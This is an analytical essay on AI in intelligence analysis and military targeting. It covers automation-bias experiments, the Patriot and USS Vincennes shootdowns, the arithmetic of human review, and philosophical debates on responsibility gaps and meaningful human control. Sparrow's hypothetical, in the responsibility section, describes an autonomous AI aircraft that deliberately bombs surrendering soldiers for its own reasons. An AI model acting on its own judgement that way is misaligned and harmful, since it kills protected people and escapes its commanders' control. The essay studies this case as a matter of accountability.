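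The office evaluates hundreds of finished papers a year against the standards. The rating scale has had critics since before language models could write such papers. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, asks, among other things, whether the method is efficient and how it treats expertise. It used to be hard to write a paper with well-described sources, explicit assumptions and sensible alternatives without doing most of the analysis, so a good paper was fair evidence of good reasoning. A model can now produce these features on request, and the CIA plans to have software compare drafts with the standards as well. A high rating will then be weaker evidence that anyone did the analysis. The office also surveys thousands of analysts and managers in confidence each year, and asking them in that survey how they reached their judgements might be more informative than rereading the papers.

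### How much sense-making to hand over

Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), a retired CIA officer and two strategists from the agency's digital directorate, make the most ambitious proposal in the CIA's journal. In *Emergent Intelligence*, they would replace the traditional cycle of collecting, processing, analysing and distributing intelligence with teams of people and AI that do all of these at once. They foresee three phases. In the first, AI automates routine tasks and officers verify its output. In the second, AI becomes a collaborator, while officers guide the hypotheses and ask the questions. In the third, AI monitors world events, develops strategies and looks for opportunities to influence adversaries, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics, strategic thinking and final decisions.

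People keep a good deal of authorship in the second phase, since whoever guides the hypotheses shapes the judgement. By the third phase, much of their remaining role is approval. Grunspan and colleagues want officers to understand how the AI generates its scenarios and to guide its use, but they don't explain how officers will keep the ability to do this once the AI does most of the analysis.

Two details of the plan also fit badly with Directive 203. In the second phase, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps", whereas the directive requires analysts to identify gaps and explain how they affect the judgement. Readers need to know if invented data fills a gap. The third phase combines analysis with action, so a system that has tried to make the foreign leader withdraw the troops would also assess whether the leader will withdraw them, and would therefore be evaluating its own work. Intelligence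 services have faced this conflict before with covert action, but separate offices could at least disagree about the results.

Two articles from September 2026 take nearly opposite views of speed. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that without radical change American intelligence may become obsolete before it notices. Schlickenmaier made a similar case in 2023 for teams that combine analysts and collectors with data engineers and software developers. The new article covers all intelligence work, not only analysis, and proposes investments and policy changes to rebuild it around software.

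In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, is more worried about how speed affects analysts. Edmondson argues that platforms that reward fast, easily readable work gradually make it harder to understand a subject deeply or to admit that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. Nobody intends this, and it rarely causes an immediate error. Edmondson recommends that analysts choose their posture explicitly rather than let the platform's incentives determine it.

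Both may well be right, but a service will know within a day if a paper on the troops arrives after the invasion, while it may not find out for years that its analysts have slowly stopped understanding the country. By then, few people may be left who could have noticed. So a service that corrects only the failures it can see will probably end up working too fast.

SCSP and ASPI fall between these positions. They want mixed teams of analysts and AI, with people keeping control and oversight, and they ask agencies to update Directive 203 to specify how far analysts will be accountable for what the AI does. Workshop participants said that analysts expect to be held accountable for assessments, so they are reluctant to trust an AI's output unless they can see all the data behind it.

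Some of the report's other recommendations would make accountability harder. SCSP and ASPI suggest that papers should need fewer layers of management review if authors use AI to check their own sourcing and logic. Many of those layers are probably redundant, but reviewers also ask authors to defend their judgements aloud, and SCSP and ASPI acknowledge that supervisors use reviews to train their staff. Their ideal system would work almost invisibly and produce drafts that read as if a colleague had written them. Pfaff, by contrast, recommends that papers mark what the AI contributed and describe the prompts behind it. This rule would be a nuisance, and analysts who rewrite a draft heavily would struggle to apply it, but it would at least show reviewers which paragraphs to ask about.

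A better idea in the SCSP–ASPI report is to treat an AI that can't fully explain itself as a source. Analysts would judge it by its past performance, look for corroboration and have people spot-check its inputs, much as they do with a human source whose motives they can't verify. This rightly treats the AI's output as evidence. But an analyst does not sign a source's report as her own judgement, so the AI should not also draft the key judgements unless she is prepared to work them out again herself.

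CETaS, a British security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, assigns responsibility in a similar way. Its *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) concludes that whichever body produces an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the AI behind it. An error rate shows how often the AI is wrong, but not why it reached a particular conclusion about 40,000 troops.

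### Two drafts with the same conclusion

An analyst could produce the same paper on the troops, word for word, in two ways. The paper says an invasion is unlikely, at about 30%, with moderate confidence. It cites twelve reports and lists the signs that would change the assessment: field hospitals near the border, a call-up of reserves, and the departure of diplomats' families. The analyst could spend four days reasoning her way to this text, or a model could draft it and she could spend an hour confirming that the reports exist, the quotations are accurate and the argument makes sense.

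A reviewer could not tell the drafts apart, and both would do equally well against the directive's checkable standards. The directive itself requires the list of signs, since papers should, where appropriate, identify indicators that "if detected, would alter judgments". Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that explicit assumptions, clear indicators and documented alternatives let a commander judge how robust an estimate is. Either draft would give the adviser that basis for judging the estimate.

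The adviser reads the paper and asks what would change the assessment. Both analysts can recite the list. Then the adviser mentions that a field hospital arrived last night.

The analyst who did the reasoning knows why field hospitals are on her list. When the same brigades came to the border last spring for an exercise, they brought no surgeons, and the lack of surgeons this time was her main reason for staying below even odds. Now that a field hospital has appeared, she would say "roughly even", unless it turns out to be a training unit, which she could check from its vehicles. She can also say that her view of the leader's intentions rests mostly on one official who has been right before, and that her confidence would collapse if that official were working for the other side. She left this out of the indicators because no satellite would detect it.

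The analyst who approved the model's draft can say that the paper treats field hospitals as a warning sign, but not how much weight they carried, because she never decided that herself. She may work out a good answer on the spot, but it will be a new judgement and may not agree with the paper. She could instead ask the model, which may well give a better answer than her colleague's. The adviser would then be hearing the model's view from someone who does not yet know whether she agrees with it.

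She could have avoided this without writing any of the draft. Before approving it, she could have covered up the conclusion, read the twelve reports and reached her own estimate, or removed each source in turn and checked whether the argument still held. The paper would then have been hers in the sense that matters to the adviser. This might take two days instead of four, which is a useful saving but would not satisfy people who want reports in minutes. It also takes expertise, which she might have lost if software had been doing her reading for several years.

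### Recording and scoring the reasoning

The example presents the human analyst too favorably. People forget why they believed things and invent tidy reasons afterwards. She may have made up her account of the surgeons on the way to the meeting. A machine's inputs and outputs can all be recorded, and anyone can run it again, so its reasoning may be easier to hold to account than hers.

The fullest proposal for such a record is The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who are building an intelligence team around AI. In their view, the finished paper was always a poor way to convey analysis because it leaves out rejected hypotheses and doubts about sources. They would record each judgement as structured data when an analyst makes it: how reliable the source is, how credible the information is, how much weight it deserves and how it bears on other events. Nobody could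 revise an entry later. As events unfolded, the team would score the forecasts and trace mistakes to particular weightings.

One proposed way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast of an invasion scores 0.09 if no invasion happens and 0.49 if one does. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Averaged over hundreds of questions, the scores distinguish good forecasters from merely confident ones, and they apply equally to people and models.

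This would improve on present practice, in which a service may never learn whether its analysts are getting better. But the proposal supports machine judgement less than it first appears to, because the reasoning it records is the analysts'. It keeps judgement human because a model's explanation for a conclusion may not match what produced it. The proposal also acknowledges that recording judgements does not by itself make anyone more accurate, and that it does not yet have a long track record.

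A defender of the model can answer that nobody needs its explanation, because engineers can test what its conclusion depends on. They can delete the official's reports from the file, run the model a hundred times and see how far the estimate moves, then do the same after adding a field hospital. These tests are better evidence than any explanation, and no one can run them on a human analyst, who can't forget a report after reading it.

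The reply partly succeeds when applied to the two drafts. Rerunning the model would answer the adviser's question in one sense, by showing what changes the model's estimate, but it would not show what should change it. Suppose the estimate rises to 55% when the hospital appears, and also when someone translates an intercepted call more bluntly. Someone has to decide that the hospital is a good reason to raise the estimate and the blunter translation is not, and that person will need to understand the country and the sources.

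Scoring is of limited help on the most important questions. Both drafts gave 30%, so they will always receive the same score, whatever reasoning lay behind them. A long record could still justify relying on the model, but wars are too rare to provide one. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% in ten similar crises and four end in invasion. The chance of exactly four is about 20% if the true probability was 30% each time, and about 21% if it was 50%. The service would learn almost nothing about which was right from ten crises, which could take perhaps two decades to occur. A sound warning can also score badly, because a president who believes it may prevent the invasion. These problems mostly disappear for frequent questions with clear answers, such as whether a ship will leave port this week. For those, a service could sensibly rely on a model with a good score even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

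The structured record has its own weakness because it logs a click on "accept" as the analyst's judgement. In the proposed system, the software flags and sorts the material, and the analyst accepts its suggestions, challenges them or adds context. If she accepts ten thousand weightings in a month, the record will be complete, searchable and impossible to alter, but it will contain very little of her thinking. Designers could reduce the problem by asking for her estimate before showing her the machine's. In the commentary on human agency in The Cipher Brief, a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation recalls that the agency's most effective systems forced users to ask better questions or challenge assumptions before acting.

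Policymakers may soon put questions to a chatbot instead of an analyst. The practitioners' proposal would let customers query the latest judgements this way at any time, and another article, The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, describes policymakers as already beginning to work with intelligence like this. The adviser could ask at midnight whether the field hospital changes anything and get a fluent answer in seconds. The chatbot can pass on the analyst's judgement if she has already recorded how much a field hospital would matter. If she never considered it, any answer beyond saying so will be the machine's own, and the adviser will need to know that before waking the president.

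## How well people check machine recommendations

Someone who reviews a machine's recommendations can approve a wrong one or reject a correct one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can persist despite contradictory information. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. The value of an officer's veto depends on how often the officer makes each error.

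Automation bias can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). If the officials' account of the Minab strike is right, staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence made an error of omission.

### When people trust too much or too little

People can become worse at checking a machine's recommendations when the machine is reliable, because few study an answer closely after seeing hundreds of correct ones. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

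Frequent false warnings can lead people to stop checking. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical treatment machine that often stopped with a poorly explained error message and a prompt to press P to proceed. The messages seldom indicated a real problem, so operators pressed P dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine did malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses.

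Hard tasks, heavy workloads and short deadlines also make people more likely to accept a machine's advice, because checking it takes attention they need elsewhere. People tend to be more averse to that advice when the stakes are high, when they are confident in their own ability, or when they have seen a normally reliable system fail. The effect of experience is less obvious. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn set out to measure it.

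### Experiments on the public, cadets and soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received a suggestion from what they were told was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

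People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds that included a suggestion. When the suggestion came from the AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which a little knowledge leads people to trust AI before they know its limits. People also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined time pressure with other kinds of difficulty, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

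Switching is an imperfect measure of bias because it includes people who correctly took good advice. The respondents also needed help, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment with Laura Samotin on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively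 tested, but this description made almost no difference to how often the civilians switched.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may help, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so they may have differed in other ways before they arrived. The cadets were also volunteers taking a short survey in which mistakes harmed no one. The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong recommendation.

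The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading. The advice was right in only about half of these rounds, so a 45% rate would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions. The count seems to include everyone who kept their original answer, even if the AI had agreed with it. The 8.3% likewise doesn't mean that cadets caught nearly 92% of the AI's errors, because some probably started with the same wrong answer the AI gave and had no reason to switch.

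*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, tested Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of a decision-support system. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI for Military Support* that the study's two experiments, with 2,015 participants, found strong algorithm aversion and no sign of the automation bias that many people fear. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many bystanders might die. The gap disappeared when the researchers provided more detail.

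This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to software. But the survey measures willingness to approve, and a soldier who approves fewer AI recommendations may be rejecting good and bad ones alike. The comparison with human intelligence can't show whether soldiers trust both sources too much. The survey also doesn't put participants under a superior who is demanding more targets, a pressure that officers in Gaza described. Kahn and colleagues, however, think the reports that reviews there lasted seconds were probably wrong. Shereshevsky himself warns against concluding too much from a single study.

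### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Patriot system had classified the friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the system mistook them for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a ballistic missile. Operators at the control station saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system that should have recognised friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

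The American inquiry into the Tornado's loss found no negligence. It found that the jet's identification equipment had failed and that the crew that shot it down had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Register (2004) reported that the British inquiry also blamed the identification failure, but described the Americans as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

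The Defense Science Board looked for causes beyond the crews. The Army had designed the Patriot's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks and trained operators to trust the software. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, more than four for every real missile. Crews trained for heavy missile attacks would have had little reason to expect false alarms to outnumber missiles. The software's actual error rate is not public, but the crews fired at two friendly aircraft and nine missiles, so almost one in five of their targets was friendly.

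The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, concludes that training, doctrine and certification can embed or reduce automation bias. It adds that mishaps remain possible even where an organisation has reduced the bias.

### The USS Vincennes

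An earlier disaster also involved the Navy's Aegis system. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis-equipped cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot down the airliner with about 290 people on board.

Data tapes from the ship show that Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly. It was climbing steadily at about 380 knots along a civilian route and sending a civilian-type transponder code. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending towards them and gaining speed. Several men later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, at a time when Aegis showed more than 12,000.

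The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traced the airliner's misidentification as a fighter to a single reading. An operator saw a military transponder code and announced a possible F-14. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport and picked up a different aircraft. Another operator put "F-14" on the large display, which everyone could see but which did not show altitude. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge the suggestion. The aircraft did not respond to the ship's warnings.

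The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that doesn't fit the story they already believe. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive, explores whether the crew confused two track numbers. The computers had given the airliner a new number, and its old one had passed to a friendly aircraft far away. During the crisis, one operator briefly called up the old number, which showed a speed of 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots the crew wrongly reported for the airliner.

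The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked the aircraft's altitude on his console but did not. He told the inquiry, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats.

The inquiry found no negligence but thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The head of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive.

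The Aegis system on the Vincennes could not identify types of aircraft, as the chairman pointed out. It supplied accurate measurements that several people never checked. Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected Aegis's identification of an airliner. The crew also trusted a wrong label on a screen, which is closer to automation bias. A rule to trust the machine more, or less, would have helped little unless it also specified which display to check.

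### What an approval does to the error rate

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 30% of the errors but also rejects 5% of the correct recommendations. The reviewer rejects 30 wrong recommendations and 45 correct ones. Of the 925 approved, 70 are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 7.6%.

These percentages are assumptions, because neither the West Point nor the Israeli results give the share of errors a working reviewer would catch. The table shows how much the outcome depends on them.

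| Reviewer | Errors approved, of 100 | Correct ones rejected, of 900 | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 30%, rejects 5% of correct ones | 70 | 45 | 7.6% |
| Catches 30%, rejects 30% of correct ones | 70 | 270 | 10% |
| Catches 60%, rejects 5% of correct ones | 40 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Catches 90%, rejects 5% of correct ones | 10 | 45 | 1.2% |

In these results, the odds that an approved recommendation is wrong equal the odds before review, multiplied by the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer approves and divided by the share of correct ones the reviewer approves. A reviewer who rejects 30% of recommendations, whether right or wrong, therefore leaves the error rate unchanged. So the aversion in the Israeli experiment can't be counted as protection. Soldiers who are warier of all AI recommendations will approve fewer strikes, but those strikes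 will be safer only if the soldiers reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than correct ones.

The value of approval also depends on the machine's error rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors stops three and rejects about 50 correct recommendations. If 500 are wrong, the same reviewer stops 150 errors and rejects 25 correct recommendations, but 42% of the approved recommendations are still wrong. Approval therefore does the most good when the machine is often wrong and the reviewer can recognize its errors. As the machine improves, there are fewer errors to stop, and research on reliable systems suggests that the reviewer also becomes less likely to notice them.

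One of the two mistakes may be much worse than the other. In the original example, review is worthwhile, ignoring the time it takes, if a wrong strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed correct one. Most people would accept that it is when the target is a house, but they might not for a ship's missile defence, where rejecting one correct warning could sink the ship.

Error rates also don't show volume. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If a tenth of the AI's recommendations were wrong, rather than all being lawful, the reviewer in the example would approve nearly 17,000 a year, including almost 1,300 errors. Shereshevsky's own concern, however, is about lawful attacks. The law permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to, and they have often held back partly because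 they couldn't find or strike everything. A reviewer who looks only for errors would not restore that restraint, even by catching every error.

### What might make reviewers better

Explanations are a popular remedy, and the Israeli experiment appears to support them. Extra detail made soldiers as willing to approve a strike based on intelligence from an AI as one based on intelligence from a human, and the researchers report that explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But making people more willing to accept advice helps only if the advice is good. In medical experiments, biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and when the advice came with explanations, accuracy was still about nine percentage points below what clinicians achieved unaided.

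Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective design measures made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. For the officer approving the truck strike, the date of the image and a second source would probably be more useful than a paragraph on why the software is confident, though even these help only with what the system shows.

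Training probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. The cadets did better than the civilians, and the Patriot crews' training taught them to trust software in conditions it was not suited to, but neither case isolates the effect of a particular course. Teaching people about AI in general may even backfire if it stops too early, since the people who followed the AI most in the nine-country study had a modest background in AI. Practice with planted errors, in roughly the mixture that operators will meet in the field, would more directly address the misplaced trust seen in the Patriot crews.

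A forced delay gives a reviewer time to check, but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Rogers had permission to fire when the airliner came within 20 miles, but he sensibly used his veto because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. He waited more than a minute, but the new information that reached him was the false report that the plane was descending. The delay would have helped more if someone had used it to read the altitude off a console.

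Adding a second reviewer reduces errors if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If each catches 30% of errors and both must approve, 49 of the 100 errors get through instead of 70. The error rate falls to 5.7%, but the reviewers also reject about 88 correct recommendations. It would take seven such reviewers to catch as many errors as one who catches 90%, and together they would reject about 30% of the correct recommendations. A second reviewer who sees the same screen and makes the same mistakes as the first catches no additional errors.

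The Vincennes had a second approval of this kind. Rogers asked the task force commander to agree to the attack, and the commander agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. The commander had no time to verify the report of an F-14, so his approval rested on the same mistake as Rogers's. Men on another American ship, the USS Sides, were watching the same aircraft with their own equipment, and at least one of them judged it to be an airliner, but that judgment never reached Rogers. To be useful, a second reviewer needs separate information and a way to interrupt.

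Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's would make them do some independent work. It would also record what they thought before the software could influence them. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant. The cadets' low rate of switching to wrong answers is encouraging, but without a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, the experiments can't show whether the method helps. It could also increase aversion to the machine's advice, since people who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it even when the advice is good. The method is practical only if reviewers can form their own judgement, which is hard when the recommendation depends on a million phone records.

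### Whether setting the aim helps

None of these experiments tests whether people who help set an aim become better at spotting recommendations that don't serve it. If they did, authorship of purpose would also prevent errors. In the aircraft task, the researchers chose the aim and gave everyone the same guide to wings and tails. The Israeli experiments varied the source of the intelligence and the detail that came with it, but not who decided what the strike was for.

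Helping to plan a strike probably makes officers better at catching some types of error but not others. An officer who helped plan the strike on the truck carrying shells should quickly see that the bridge's collapse has removed the reason for it, but would be no better than another officer at telling an army truck from a farmer's.

Knowing the purpose could also make some errors harder to see. The Vincennes crew understood that their aim was to protect the ship. They had read warnings of an attack over the July 4th weekend and knew that F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The air-threat adviser admitted that these reports had influenced his judgement. The reports made it too easy for the crew to see an unknown aircraft as part of an attack. People who have written a plan may likewise be slow to question a recommendation that would carry it out.

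An experiment could separate these effects. Half of a set of officers would write the aim of an operation, and the other half would receive the same aim in writing. Both groups would then review recommendations with two kinds of planted error: targets the software had misidentified, and targets it had identified correctly but that no longer served the aim.

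## Responsibility and the argument for authorship

Such an experiment might find that officers who write an aim catch no more errors than officers who receive one. Authorship could still matter because people want someone to answer for a strike that kills the wrong person. Philosophers disagree about who that can be if a machine chose the target.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The best-known argument for a responsibility gap comes from Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which appeared sixteen years before *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

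1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The people who programmed a truly autonomous weapon cannot justly bear it.
3. The commander who ordered the weapon into battle cannot justly bear it either.
4. Nor can the weapon itself.
5. Armies therefore may not use such weapons.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

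The demand for a responsible person rests partly on respect for the dead. Sparrow argues that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing people, we treat the victims like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The demand is also practical, since nobody can prosecute a crime that has no culprit. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave no one to blame, but objects to weapons that typically do so.

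Programmers may escape blame because they warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also make choices that they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces would rather hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow replies that this treats a smart weapon as an inaccurate dumb one. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does but do not determine it.

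The remaining candidate is the machine. Holding it responsible implies that we could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that moves us. It also requires that we would feel we had wronged the machine if we later found it innocent. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that adults do not fully control them but not mature enough to deserve punishment.

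Sparrow thought human approval would avoid the problem for a while. He expected armies to then come under pressure to drop the approval step, because battles were speeding up and enemies could jam the link to the operator. A version of the problem also remains when a person makes the final decision. Sparrow's example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marking friend or foe. If a wrong icon leads the pilot to kill someone, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 relied on icons much like these.

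### What commanders can answer for

Miller (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, argues that a weapon's unpredictability does not excuse the people who use it. Politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller also treats control as a matter of degree. People may have enough control over a short-range drone with a small warhead if the drone cannot learn during a mission and flies over trenches that civilians left long ago.

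Under this reply, someone is to blame, but for a different wrong. An officer who launches a weapon that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bombing surrendering soldiers has risked their lives but has not decided to kill them. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that this difference matters in court. War crimes require intent or knowledge, and if the machine made a bizarre error, a court might find neither in anyone. They also reject state compensation as a substitute, because criminal law serves the separate purpose of declaring that a person did wrong. Miller may therefore have closed the gap in moral responsibility but not the one in criminal responsibility.

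In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues from military practice that responsibility in war is always shared. The main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in murdering an Iraqi family. Green had told his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had listed it as his only interest on a mental health form. His superiors did not want the murders, but they left an obviously dangerous man armed, and his guilt does not reduce theirs. In international law, the Yamashita standard, named after a Japanese general executed for his troops' atrocities in the Second World War, similarly holds commanders responsible for what they should have known.

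Schieman would apply the same rule to machines, and notes that navies have already done so. The US Navy's Captor mine, in service from the late 1970s, launched a torpedo when it detected sounds it classified as a Soviet submarine. It must sometimes have been prone to error, so commanders had to choose where and when to lay it. If this places a heavy burden on them, Schieman writes, "so much the worse for fairness".

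That remark concedes part of Sparrow's argument that autonomous weapons are unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame. The comparison with Green also works best when there are warning signs, and Green's superiors had plenty. A commander with a new weapon may have only a test report, and passing every test doesn't indicate what a machine will do in a situation nobody tested.

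Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of high standing accepts responsibility for the actions of military robots. Victims' relatives would then have someone to confront, and ministers might become more careful. But volunteering for blame does not make a person guilty, so the arrangement does more to provide someone to blame than to achieve justice.

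The best reply to Sparrow is to dispute the first premise. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, distinguishes responsibility from blame. Some person or institution is always responsible for a killing by an autonomous weapon, but there may be nobody who deserves blame. Simpson finds this acceptable if the weapon puts non-combatants at less risk than an army without it would, and at as little risk as technology allows. Sparrow already tolerates blameless accidents, so it is hard to see why an army should prefer soldiers who kill more civilians by mistake to machines that kill fewer. The victims' relatives would still be owed an explanation, and Simpson's view requires somebody who can give one.

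### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to specify what kind of control would prevent a responsibility gap. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one decision-making process, and adapt both tests to it.

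Their tracking condition requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person's belief tracks a fact if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Applied to a weapon, this means that the system would detect children near the target if they were there, would not detect any if there were none, and must change its behaviour accordingly.

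A good record does not prove that a system meets the condition, because the condition concerns what would happen in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It was responding to the snow behind the wolves, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, software that learned to recognise army trucks from pictures taken at bases might be responding to the fences.

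Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. A gap opens when the programmers know the machine's limits but assume commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. If the officials' account is accurate, Minab came close to this. Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, and Palantir said identifying such deficiencies was not its responsibility.

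Neither condition mentions an approval step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that being in the loop is not sufficient for control, since a person there may know too little or may influence only the less important parts of the process. Nor is it necessary, because people can control a result from a distance in space and time. Approval can still help. If an officer hears that the bridge has collapsed and refuses the strike on the ammunition truck, the officer and the drones together have responded to a relevant reason. An automatic update to the drones' orders could also produce that response. SCSP's footnote on human control uses versions of both conditions.

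Tracking resembles authorship of purpose because it requires the system to follow people's reasons when those reasons change. But it sets fewer limits on whose reasons count, so they may be a designer's or a legislator's, and they may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control on this theory and is plainly guilty.

The theory is stricter in practice than it sounds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of 2018 could not track what matters on a crowded battlefield, and they doubted that commanders understood the robots well enough to meet the tracing condition.

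### Wood on extending and offloading the will

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, thinks that tracking is too demanding a requirement. Suppose a thermostat keeps an office at 72°F, and a colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is coming to visit. The thermostat has no information about the visit, and its owner forgets to turn it up. Wood says the owner controlled the thermostat throughout and is at fault for forgetting. Weapons do not respond to moral reasons either, and the law has never required them to.

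The objection partly fails, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system. The thermostat does not need to track the colleague's health if its owner does. They and Wood still disagree about the forgetful owner, who in Wood's view has control but uses it badly.

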